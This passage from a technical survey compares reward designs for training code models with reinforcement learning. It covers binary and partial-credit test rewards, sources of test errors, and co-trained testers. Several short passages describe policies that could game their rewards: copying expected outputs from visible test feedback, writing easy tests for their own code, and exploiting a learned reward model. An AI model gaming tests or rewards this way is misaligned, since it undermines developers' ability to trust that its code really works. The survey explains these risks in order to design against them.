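A more elaborate scheme comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*. They found that easy tests usually far outnumber hard ones. In a collection of contest problems called TACO, for 53% of the problems, more than nine tenths of the tests were already easy for the model they were about to train, meaning that over 80% of its programs passed them. Giving each easy test a lower weight may not be enough, because there are so many of them. Their method, VeRPO, also divides each weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty:

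$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\alpha\rho_j)}{\hat{N}(\rho_j)+\delta}, \qquad \hat{N}(\rho_j) = \sum_{j'} \exp\left(-\frac{(\rho_j-\rho_{j'})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the share of the current group's programs that pass test $j$, so the weights change as the policy improves. The numerator gives more weight to tests that few programs pass, with $\alpha$ set to 2. The denominator is a smoothed count of tests with similar pass rates, where $\sigma$ sets how similar they must be and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A program's partial credit is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes.

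Wang and colleagues give an example with 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20% pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. A has the higher pass rate, 0.82 to 0.50. With difficulty weights alone, A still scores higher, 13.5 to 10.9. With the division by $\hat{N}$ as well, B scores higher, 0.41 to 0.14.

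An older version of partial credit is the last term in RLTF, where Liu and colleagues set the reward to

$$R_{adaptive} = -0.3 + 1.3\,\frac{N_{pass}}{N_{pass}+N_{fail}}$$

This rescales the pass rate to run from -0.3 to +1, CodeRL's two highest rewards, which it gives to a program that runs but fails and to a correct one. The update subtracts the reward of the best program the policy has written so far for the same problem, which cancels the -0.3. In GRPO, the whole rescaling would make no difference, because subtracting the mean removes any constant added to the rewards and dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant factor.

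The next table shows the scores of five programs for the second-largest task, whose tests are, in order, `[3, 1, 2]`, `[5, 5, 4]`, `[-1, -5]` and `[0, 9, 9, 9]`. The scores for the level schemes are based on an assumed split into an easy level worth 0.4, which contains only the ordinary list `[3, 1, 2]`, and a hard level worth 0.6, which contains the other three tests. The VeRPO weights are computed from the five programs as one group, with $\sigma$ set to half the standard deviation of the tests' pass rates, as in Wang and colleagues' examples.

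| Program | Tests passed | Binary | Pass rate | RLTF term | Strict levels | Soft levels | Squared run before first failure | VeRPO partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 0 | 4th | 0 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Sorts but keeps duplicates | 1st, 3rd | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Returns the smallest value | 2nd, 3rd, 4th | 0 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 |
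| Starts its running maximum at 0 | 1st, 2nd, 4th | 0 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Correct | All | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The program that returns the smallest value solves the wrong problem. It passes three tests only because each of those lists contains just two distinct values, so the smallest is also the second largest. The sorting program only needs to remove duplicates to be correct, but it passes just two tests. It therefore has a lower pass rate even though it is closer to a correct solution.

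Strict levels and the squared rule avoid this mistake here only because of details that have little to do with the programs. If `[3, 1, 2]` came last instead of first, the squared rule would give the smallest-value program 0.56 and the sorting program 0. VeRPO's weights are odd with so few tests. The fourth test is the easiest, but it gets twice the weight of any other because no other test shares its pass rate. Wang and colleagues designed the correction for large test suites, and their training problems average 104 tests each.

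### What recent models use

Model developers use different rules. *DeepSeek-R1* describes checking contest programs against a fixed set of tests. According to *MiMo*, DeepSeek rewards a program only if it passes them all. In *CWM* (2025), the report on an open coding model from Meta, an answer earns +1 if it contains exactly one marked code block and its program passes every test within the time and memory limits. Any other answer earns -1.

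By contrast, *X-Coder* (2026) uses the fraction of tests passed as the reward, so a test with a wrong expected answer lowers a correct program's score instead of reducing it to zero. Li and colleagues note that PRIME and CURE, two other recent training methods, also use pass rates.

Tasks in a code repository need a stricter definition of passing. The policy gets an existing project and a description of a bug, and has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real GitHub issues, divides the relevant tests into those that fail before the fix and should pass after it, and those that pass already and should continue to pass. If $F$ and $P$ are these two sets, a patch succeeds when

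$$s_k = 1 \quad \text{for every } k \in F \cup P$$

Partial credit over all the tests would work badly here. Suppose 3 tests fail at the start and 97 pass. A patch that changes nothing has a pass rate of 0.97, while one that fixes the bug completely but breaks four of the passing tests gets 0.96. A policy trained on this reward could learn to leave the code alone. A designer who wants partial credit could instead count only the tests in $F$, and give credit only when every test in $P$ still passes.

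*DeepSeek-R1* used about 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, each with tests that partly or completely fail at the start, and required the corrected code to pass all of them. For repository tasks, *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model from Alibaba, bases the reward on whether the agent completed the task and subtracts a penalty if it ran out of turns. Running a repository's tests can take a lot of computation, and Masud and colleagues describe SWE-RL, which skips execution and rewards similarity to the known patch.

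### The argument for partial credit

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. When every rollout for a problem fails, the binary reward provides no learning signal.
2. A program that passes more tests is nearer to a correct program.
3. So rewarding the fraction of tests passed moves the policy towards correct programs, even on problems it cannot yet solve.

The claim about the missing signal follows directly from the GRPO formula. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with repeated attempts, 60% to 70% of groups were degenerate under the binary reward, while the share stayed below 25% for most of training with VeRPO. Some of those degenerate groups must have contained only correct programs, where partial credit cannot help. *MiMo* adds that failed groups make dynamic sampling inefficient, because the system must generate them before discarding them.

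It is much less certain that a program that passes more tests is nearer to a correct one. Human contests give partial points, but an olympiad subtask often only limits the size of the input, so a contestant can earn its points with a slow method that would never solve the full problem. That is fair for ranking contestants, but for training, a partly successful program is nearer only if making it more likely also makes correct programs more likely.

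### A controlled comparison

Li and colleagues used GRPO to train three models with each reward, keeping everything else the same. Two were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-4B. The third, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was an instruction-following model. They repeated the comparison with RLOO on the DeepSeek model.

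Each run lasted 768 updates, with 16 rollouts per problem. The training set combined the older LiveCodeBench problems with 2,641 from LeetCodeDataset, which is drawn from the practice site LeetCode. The test set had 403 problems, including 228 from LeetCodeDataset. Li and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and did not penalise drift from the initial model, so that differences between runs would come from the reward.

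| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

At pass@1, the pass-rate reward finished between 0.3 points ahead and 2.2 points behind. At pass@16 it was behind in every comparison, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. This is the opposite of what we would expect if partial credit helped the policy solve problems it otherwise could not, because that benefit should appear when the policy gets many attempts.

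The gaps are small. For the DeepSeek model with GRPO, given 16 attempts per problem, the binary-trained policy solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate policy never solved, and the pass-rate policy solved 8 that the binary-trained one never solved. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in five. Binary reward did better in all four comparisons, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the comparisons share a test set. The results are stronger evidence that pass-rate reward does not help than that it does harm.

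The two policies solved almost the same training problems. Of the 3,521, both solved 2,650, both failed 774, and exactly one solved the other 97.

Rewarding the pass rate sped up early learning for the DeepSeek model under GRPO, but the binary reward later caught up. The early lead was smaller under RLOO, and Li and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one program in a group of 16 passes one test out of 100 and the others pass none. Its advantage is 0.01 under RLOO but 3.87 under GRPO, the same as a fully correct program would get under GRPO if the other 15 failed every test.

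Li and colleagues then tried two ways to improve the pass-rate reward for the DeepSeek model with GRPO. One gave more weight to harder tests, following *MiMo*. They had three models attempt each problem, then divided its tests into easy, medium and hard by how often the attempts passed them. With this reward, the DeepSeek model reached 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16, slightly worse than with the plain pass rate. Li and colleagues call their version a best-effort approximation, because *MiMo* does not give all the details of its method.

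The other variant switched from the pass rate to the binary reward after 256 updates, a schedule that might keep the pass rate's faster start without its later disadvantage. It finished at 40.6% and 57.8%, against 40.6% and 57.6% for the binary reward throughout. Switching therefore made up the pass rate's loss at pass@16 but did essentially no better than using the binary reward from the start. DELTA, an earlier method, used the same sequence on synthetic tasks to help policies discover new algorithms.

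### Why passing more tests can lead away from a solution

Li and colleagues found that programs often passed some of the tests but not all. Among groups whose rewards were not all equal, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs in these groups had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. This ruled out one possible explanation, that the pass rate was almost binary in practice, so they examined the direction in which partial credit pushed the policy.

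They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and found problems where no program in the group was fully correct. These are the cases where partial credit is supposed to help most. For 392 of them, they obtained a correct program $y_{\text{full}}$ from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. They then applied one small update using the group's ordinary GRPO advantages and measured whether it made the correct program more likely:

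$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\sum_i A_i\,g_i$$

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{full}} \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ writes program $y$, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, written $g_i$, is the direction of change that makes program $y_i$ more likely. The correct program was used only for measurement, never for training. For a small step, the change is approximately

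$$\Delta \approx \eta\sum_i A_i\,\langle g_i,\ g_{\text{full}}\rangle$$

Here $g_{\text{full}}$ is the gradient for the correct program, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures how much two gradients point in the same direction. Rewarding a failed program therefore helps only if making it more likely also makes the correct program more likely.

Across the 392 problems, $\Delta$ clustered close to zero. The binary reward would have given exactly zero, since all its advantages vanish, so partial credit produced an update in these groups but hardly any progress. When Li and colleagues added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group, $\Delta$ became clearly positive under either reward. This is partly expected, since the added program was a rewrite of the solution they were measuring, so the near-zero result without it is more informative.

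They then repeated the probe one program at a time on 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, some programs pushed the policy towards the correct solution and others pushed it away, so their effects largely cancelled out.

To find out why, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. It classed a program as *helpful* if it was close to the correct solution and looked fixable with small changes, and as *harmful* if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a shortcut that fits the tests, or was far too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds in the same group. In 116 of those, the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. In 225 of the 392 problems, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one, so the update made the harmful program more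 likely and the helpful one less likely.

In one example from Li and colleagues, the task is to compute a matrix in which each entry is the product of all the other entries in a grid, modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplies everything into one enormous integer and divides by each entry. It passes 84% of the tests but times out as the numbers grow. Another program in the group passes fewer tests because of a logical error, but Li and colleagues judge it closer to a workable solution. The brute-force program still gets the higher pass-rate reward, even though it would need a different method to pass the remaining 16%.

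The same thing happens with the second-largest task. If the group consists of the four wrong programs in the earlier table, the pass rate gives the smallest-value program a GRPO advantage of +0.90 and the sorting program -0.30. The update then makes the smallest-value program more likely, although it reflects a misunderstanding of the task, and makes the nearly correct sorting program less likely.

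So the argument for partial credit fails because passing more tests doesn't reliably mean being nearer to a solution. The pass rate is some guide, since in 202 of the 318 mixed groups the best helpful program did at least as well as the best harmful one. But it is wrong often enough to explain why updates based on it make so little progress.

The labels are open to question, because a program whose core algorithm differs from that of DeepSeek-R1's solution may still be close to another correct solution. Li and colleagues checked how much the results depended on the judge by trying four versions of the instructions with two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.4. The share of mixed groups in which a harmful program ranked first stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. The share with reversed advantages varied much more, from 21.5% to 57.5%, and the headline figure of 225 out of 392 is the highest of the eight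 combinations. Hiding the pass rate from DeepSeek-R1 lowered this share to 41.9%, and with GPT-5.4 it never exceeded 26.6%.

The probe measures only a single update at one early checkpoint, and small effects can accumulate over hundreds of updates. It also tracks only one correct program per problem, so it would miss progress towards a different solution. The final test scores do not have these weaknesses, and they also show no lasting benefit from partial credit.

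The result may not hold for other models, tasks or training methods. The models had 4 to 7 billion parameters, and all the tasks were short Python problems from contest and practice sites. None of the runs used a critic, so PPO, which uses one, might behave differently. Li and colleagues also used the same training settings for every reward, so a pass-rate run might do better with settings tuned for it.

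### Combining partial credit with the binary reward

Wang and colleagues' experiments support the finding that plain pass rate does not help, but suggest that a carefully weighted version can. They trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems, with 10 rollouts per problem. In their main ablation, the policy had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results after each one. Their method, VeRPO, computes one advantage from the weighted partial credit of each attempt and another from whether the final program passes every test, then adds the two. The table shows pass@1 on LiveCodeBench and a set of Codeforces problems.

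| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 30.50% | 31.61% |
| Pass rate alone | 29.64% | 29.41% |
| Difficulty weights alone | 30.28% | 35.23% |
| Full VeRPO weights alone | 31.14% | 37.62% |
| VeRPO without partial credit | 30.64% | 34.68% |
| VeRPO's binary term plus pass rate | 32.00% | 35.75% |
| VeRPO's binary term plus difficulty weights | 30.57% | 35.11% |
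| Full VeRPO | 33.07% | 40.44% |

Plain pass rate did worse than binary reward on both sets. Full VeRPO beat standard GRPO by 8.83 points on Codeforces. Without partial credit, VeRPO still beat standard GRPO by about 3 points, since it differs in other ways, including a larger reward for solving a problem in fewer attempts. Partial credit with the full weights added the remaining 5.8 points, while adding plain pass rate to the same binary term gained only 1.1 points.

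Wang and colleagues say that difficulty weighting without the density correction did worse than a binary reward, especially on harder benchmarks. Their figures show this on LiveCodeBench, but on Codeforces difficulty weighting did 3.6 points better.

VeRPO's average gain over a binary reward across six benchmarks was 1.26 points with only one attempt per problem, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, and 3.12 points when the policy was trained and tested with repeated attempts. A better reward for failed attempts may matter more when the policy can then repair them. The two studies also weighted tests differently. Li and colleagues fixed each test's difficulty in advance using other models and had no separate binary term, while VeRPO recalculates its weights from the current policy's programs and keeps full correctness as a second signal.

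*Selective Left-Shift* gives partial credit through a reward that rises with the number of tests passed and includes a score for building without errors. It sets all the advantages in a group to zero unless at least one program earns the maximum reward, so groups without a complete success have no effect on the update. Partial credit was meant to make those groups useful for training, but discarding them makes sense if their signal is as weak as Li and colleagues' probe suggests.

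But the update can still make wrong approaches more likely in the groups that remain. When all five second-largest programs form one group, the pass rate gives the correct program an advantage of +1.37 and the smallest-value program +0.39, so both become more likely. The binary reward gives the correct program +2.0 and every other program -0.5.

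## Where the tests come from, and what bad tests do

The accuracy of a reward for passing tests depends on the tests. A training set may have too few tests, which lets wrong programs pass, or wrong expected outputs, which make correct programs fail. Careful human-written tests are expensive, and tests from most cheaper sources have more of one fault or the other.

### False passes and false failures

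Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's programs are correct. Let $\alpha$ be the share of wrong programs that pass every test (false passes), and $\beta$ the share of correct programs that fail at least one (false failures). Under the binary reward, the share of rewarded programs that are correct is

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}$$

False passes do the most damage on hard problems, where few programs are correct. If 10% of 1,000 programs are correct, and the tests pass all of those and 10% of the wrong ones, then 100 correct programs and 90 wrong ones pass. Only 53% of the rewarded programs are correct, and GRPO gives both kinds the same advantage. With the same tests, the figure is 91% when half the programs are correct and 9% when only 1% are.

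HumanEval+ adds many more tests to HumanEval's 164 problems, which exposes some false passes. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 36.6% of the problems by the original tests and 31.1% by the extended ones, while the much stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct solved 91.5% and 86.0%. For each model, the difference is nine programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. These false passes made up 15% of the weaker model's passes and 6% of the stronger model's, but 8% of the weaker model's wrong programs and 39% of the stronger model's. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, so $\alpha$ can rise as the policy improves, and tests that were good enough at the start of training may not be later.

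Adding tests reduces false passes but increases false failures, unless the expected outputs are nearly perfect. Under the binary reward, a single wrong expected output fails every correct program. If each expected output has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a problem with 16 tests has a 15% chance of containing at least one error, and a problem with 104 tests, the average in VeRPO's training set, has a 65% chance.

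If no program can pass, the group is degenerate and the problem is wasted. It is worse when a wrong program passes and a correct one fails. Suppose the test writer for the second-largest task overlooked the word "distinct" and expected 5 for `[5, 5, 4]` and 9 for `[0, 9, 9, 9]`. The program that sorts the list but keeps duplicates now passes all four tests, while the correct program passes two. Training with the binary reward then makes the buggy program more likely and the correct one less likely.

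A faulty test gives the same verdict on the same program every time, so the policy can learn the mistake. If test errors occurred at random instead, they would mostly add noise, and correct programs would still earn more reward on average as long as $\alpha + \beta < 1$.

### Tests written by people

Even human-written tests need checking. In *StepCoder*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) found APPS problems that lacked an input, output or reference solution; reference solutions that did not compile or run; and expected outputs that did not match the reference solution's output. They removed the incomplete entries, standardized the input and output format, and ran the tests for each problem. Where outputs disagreed, they read the problem description and corrected the expected output or dropped the problem.

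The cleaned set, APPS+, has 7,456 problems, compared with 10,000 in APPS. The difference doesn't measure the tests' error rate, because the cleaning removed some entries for being incomplete and kept others after correcting their outputs. Such cleaning also does little for problems whose tests are correct but too few. In one APPS example, Dou and colleagues found that a test input ran only 75% of the reference solution's code, so that test could not reveal a mistake in the rest.

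Contest sites usually publish a few example tests and keep the others private. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this split. The policy gets up to three attempts at a problem. After each failed attempt, it receives any errors and the public test results, then tries again. Once the public tests pass or the attempts run out, the system runs the final program on the private tests too. The reward is +1 if every public and private test passes and -1 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.2 for any answer that contains no valid code.

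If the reward depended only on tests whose results the policy had seen, the policy could copy the expected outputs from the feedback into its next program. Keeping some tests private prevents this, and running only the public ones between attempts also saves time. Each problem then needs both kinds of tests, so Gehring and colleagues discarded 669 of the 13,328 training problems in CodeContests, a collection of contest problems, because they lacked public or private tests.

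On the CodeContests test set, training raised the share of problems solved within three attempts from 10.5% to 16.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27.5% to 40.1% for the 70B version. Before training, feedback was of little use, and the 8B model solved slightly more problems with three independent attempts (11.8%) than with feedback (10.5%). When Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with results from an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired far fewer programs, so they had evidently learned to use the test results. Training also lowered the 8B model's score on independent attempts from 11.8% to 9.7%.

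### Expected outputs from a reference program

A designer who has one correct program can make as many tests as needed by choosing inputs and recording the program's outputs. Nobody has to work out the answers by hand, so the inputs can be deliberately large or awkward.

Tests recorded from a reference program's outputs can be wrong because the program has bugs or because the task never allowed the inputs. For example, if the task is to find the second-largest distinct value in a list, `[7, 7]` has no answer. If the reference program returns `None`, the recorded test will fail a program that raises an error instead, although the task specifies neither behavior. Recorded outputs can also fail correct programs when a task has several right answers, such as finding a shortest route through a maze. Those tasks need a checker that decides whether an answer is valid.

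### Tests written by a model

A language model can write both the inputs and the expected outputs of a test. Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023) trained on automatically generated tests in *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*, and AceCoder later used language models to do so on a much larger scale.

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite 124,006 coding tasks from existing datasets as clearly specified problems and to write about 20 tests for each. Many of the expected outputs were wrong, so they had a stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write one program per problem, and they deleted every test that its program failed. They then dropped any problem with fewer than five tests left.

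This left 87,149 problems and 1.38 million tests, about 61% of the original tests. At least one program passes all of a problem's remaining tests, so those tests cannot contradict each other. But the filter keeps a wrong expected output whenever both models make the same mistake. It must also have discarded some correct tests because the larger model's program was wrong, and these are likely to be the hard ones that catch subtle bugs.

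Training with a binary reward on the hardest quarter of the problems raised the average score over several benchmarks from 49.6% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 55.2% to 55.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base, which had no instruction tuning, the HumanEval+ score rose from 53% to 78% after only 80 updates, while the LiveCodeBench score fell slightly, from 28.7% to 28.5%.

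*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later reported almost the reverse. The coder model scored 80.5% on HumanEval+ both before and after AceCoder's training, but its LiveCodeBench score rose from 19.9% to 29.0%. Different prompts are a likely reason, and the LiveCodeBench releases also differed. The 25-point gain probably depended a good deal on how the untrained model responded to the prompt.

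In *CODESCALER*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models improved more when trained on a dataset with verified tests than on two larger synthetic datasets with automatically generated tests. They trained the same models on each dataset with GRPO and a binary reward. The verified dataset was DeepCoder, with 24,000 problems, and the synthetic ones were rStarCoder and KodCode. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 25.0% to 37.0% with DeepCoder, 35.4% with rStarCoder and 33.5% with KodCode. The 14B model rose from 31.8% to 39.1%, 38.4% and 37.7%, respectively.

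These datasets differ in their problems as well as their tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of test noise. It still suggests that imperfect tests are usable, since even KodCode produced about 70% of DeepCoder's improvement for the smaller model and 80% for the larger. Zeng and colleagues isolated the effect of filtering more cleanly, but on a different task. They trained a reward model with and without the filter and used it to pick the best of 16 programs. Filtering raised the average score from 45.2% to 47.7% for programs from Llama 3.1 8B, and from 56.6% to 57.6% for those from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

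### Training the tester along with the coder

One can also train a model to write better tests instead of filtering a fixed set. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURE, which trains a single model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The system runs every program on all of these tests and on trusted tests from the dataset, and the results on the trusted tests determine the coder's reward. CURE needs no reference program, but it needs these labelled tests during training.

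Trusted tests first sort programs into correct and wrong, and the tester's reward depends on how those programs do on the test it generates. If all the correct programs pass, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail. If even one correct program fails, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass. Rewarding tests only for passing correct programs would encourage trivial tests.

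The design comes from a calculation of when generated tests favour correct programs. Let $p_u$ be the probability that a generated test is right, $p_{01}$ the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and $p_{00}$ the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. If correct programs pass all right tests and no wrong ones, a correct program passes a random test with probability $p_u$, and a wrong program with probability $p_u p_{01} + (1-p_u)p_{00}$. The difference is

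$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

When $\mu$ is positive, ranking programs by how many tests they pass becomes more reliable as the number of tests grows. In one experiment, CURE reached $p_{01} = 36.5\%$ and $p_{00} = 9.1\%$. At those values, $\mu$ is positive whenever more than about 13% of the tests are right. This threshold is low because a wrong test usually expects an output that no program prints.

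This tolerance for bad tests depends on counting how many tests a program passes. On LiveCodeBench, 81% of the tests written by CURE's 14B model were correct. At that rate, if the errors are independent, a correct program passes all 16 tests only about 4% of the time, so a binary reward over unfiltered model-written tests would reject nearly every correct program. Li and colleagues found that partial credit helps little when the tests are reliable, but it is hard to do without when this many are wrong.

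CURE raised test accuracy by an average of 37.8 percentage points over the original 7B and 14B Qwen models, and the share of problems solved in one attempt by 5.3 points. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct improved about as much over 150 updates when its reward came from tests written by CURE's trained 4B model as when it came from labelled tests. The 4B model had itself learned from labelled tests, but new problems no longer needed them.

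A model that writes both programs and tests has an incentive to write easy tests, especially if it can see the program it is testing. CURE avoids this by basing the coder's reward on trusted tests. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the work between two models with opposed rewards. The coder earns more for passing tests, and the tester earns more when programs fail. The tester can then safely read each program and write tests that target its weak points. The system also stores and reuses tests that earlier programs failed, so that old bugs do not return.

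With opposed rewards, the tester could make every program fail by giving wrong expected outputs. Code-A1 prevents this by running a reference program and replacing any wrong expected output with that program's answer. Half of the tester's reward depends on the share of its tests that were valid as written. Code-A1 matched or beat training on human-annotated tests for Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes, but it needs a reference program for every problem, whereas CURE does not.

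### When code and tests share a mistake

Without trusted tests or a reference program, a designer can use agreement among samples instead. One method samples many programs, runs them on the same input, and takes the most common output as the expected one. Another samples both programs and tests and keeps those that agree with each other. *CodeT*, an early example of the second method, relied on the idea that there are more ways to be wrong than right, so correct programs and tests should agree more often than wrong ones.

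Voting on the programs' outputs is reliable only if the wrong programs make different mistakes. If 30% of programs for finding the second-largest distinct number in a list are correct and no wrong output is shared by more than 10%, the vote finds the right answer. But if 40% of the programs fail to remove duplicates, the vote on `[5, 5, 4]` gives 5 instead of 4, and training on it would reward the error. Tasks with yes-or-no answers are especially risky because all the wrong programs give the same output.

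In the CURE formula, if every wrong test expects exactly what the wrong program prints, $p_{00}$ rises from 9.1% to 100%, and the share of right tests that must be exceeded for $\mu$ to be positive rises from 13% to 61%. Below that share, adding tests makes it more likely that wrong programs rank above correct ones.

*CoSPlay* (2026), which generates programs and tests together when solving a problem, reports a generated test with a valid input but the wrong expected output, so a wrong program passed and a correct reference solution failed. The system looks for tests that only a few programs pass and rewrites them, using the program that passed as an example of what to avoid. This helps when an isolated program happens to match a wrong test, but it would miss a mistake that most of the programs share. *BACE* (2026) describes how such errors can compound when programs and tests evolve together.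 Faulty tests eliminate valid programs, the surviving programs fit the faulty tests, and both drift away from the task. To counter this, *BACE* also requires programs to pass a fixed set of anchor tests.

When a model sees its own faulty code before writing tests, the tests are more likely to share the code's mistakes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs for three benchmarks, and kept wrong programs that failed at most half of the reference tests. Tests written before any code caught 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. They chose subtle faults, so these rates are lower than they would be for ordinary bugs, but a policy near the limit of its ability produces many subtle faults.

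Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not adopt the first agent's interpretation of the task. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that the second agent can adopt it by reading the first agent's code, explanation or tests, and that two copies of one model may make the same errors even when neither sees the other's work.

### Properties that must hold for any input

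Some checks need no expected output. For example, reordering a list should not change its second-largest value. The next table shows whether the earlier programs satisfy four such properties on lists with at least two distinct values. "No" means the program breaks the property on at least one such list.

| Program | Reordering the list changes nothing | Repeating an element changes nothing | Adding 10 to every element adds 10 to the answer | The answer is in the list, and exactly one distinct value exceeds it |
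|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sorts but keeps duplicates | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Starts its running maximum at 0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Returns the smallest value | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three properties are quick to check on millions of random lists, and together they catch three of the four bugs. But the smallest value also satisfies all three, so they can't expose the program that returns it, however many lists are tested. The last property defines the right answer completely, but checking it takes about as much code as solving the task. Complete properties are most useful where checking is much easier than solving, as with factoring a large number.

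### Tasks whose answers the interpreter supplies

A policy can also invent its own tasks, provided that running code settles the answer. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues had one model propose tasks and solve them, starting from a single trivial program that returns its input. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output that Python produces. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

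- Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
- Given the program and the output, it finds an input that produces that output. Any such input counts.
- Given some input-output pairs and a short description, it writes the program. The system holds back half of the pairs, so a program that merely lists the visible answers fails.

Before accepting a proposed program, the system checks that it runs, that it avoids a list of risky packages, and that it gives the same output twice. The solver's answer earns 1 if it is right, -0.5 if it is wrong but properly formatted, and -1 if the format is wrong. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate $\bar{r}$ over several attempts:

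$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1-\bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A task solved once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one solved half the time gets 0.5.

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Coder this way raised its average over three coding benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6%, mostly because its LiveCodeBench score rose from 19.9% to 31.7%. In the same evaluation, training on AceCoder's 22,000 problems with model-written tests raised the model's average to 60.0%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved less, from 52.0% to 55.2%, and its HumanEval+ score fell from 73.2% to 71.3%.

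The interpreter is a perfect oracle here because every question is about what a given program does, but it cannot check whether a program does what somebody wanted. Even in the third kind of task, the hidden pairs come from an existing program, and nothing checks that the description matches it. The results suggest that learning to reason about programs also helps a policy write them from descriptions, but this kind of training does little to correct a policy that misreads descriptions.

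### Predicting the result instead of running the tests

A learned reward model can replace the tests during training by scoring a program from its text, but earlier attempts were unreliable. When Zeng and colleagues trained the base coder model with their own reward model, it averaged 49.1%, compared with 52.3% when they trained it with tests. They suspected reward hacking.

CodeScaler is a more successful version. Zhu and colleagues first trained a policy on DeepCoder with ordinary test rewards and saved the programs it wrote. They then paired programs for the same problem, one that passed every test and one that failed, and trained a reward model to score the passing program higher. They also added programs written for other problems as negative examples.

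A reward model may give a high score to plausible code that does not even parse, so the system first extracts a single code block and checks its syntax. If $z$ is the model's raw score, the final reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \ln(1+e^z) & \text{if the code is valid} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The logarithm is always positive, which guarantees that valid code scores above invalid code.

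With DeepCoder's problems, CodeScaler beat the binary test reward by an average of 1.55 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 4.23 points for Qwen3-14B-Base. With the two synthetic datasets, the gains were 0.6 to 2.2 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to CodeScaler's finer scale of scores, which can distinguish programs that get the same binary reward.

CodeScaler needs no tests, so training could also include 20,000 new problems that had none. With these included, the 8B model scored 14.64 points above its score before training. The new problems contributed only about one point of that gain, raising the average from 38.6% to 39.6%.

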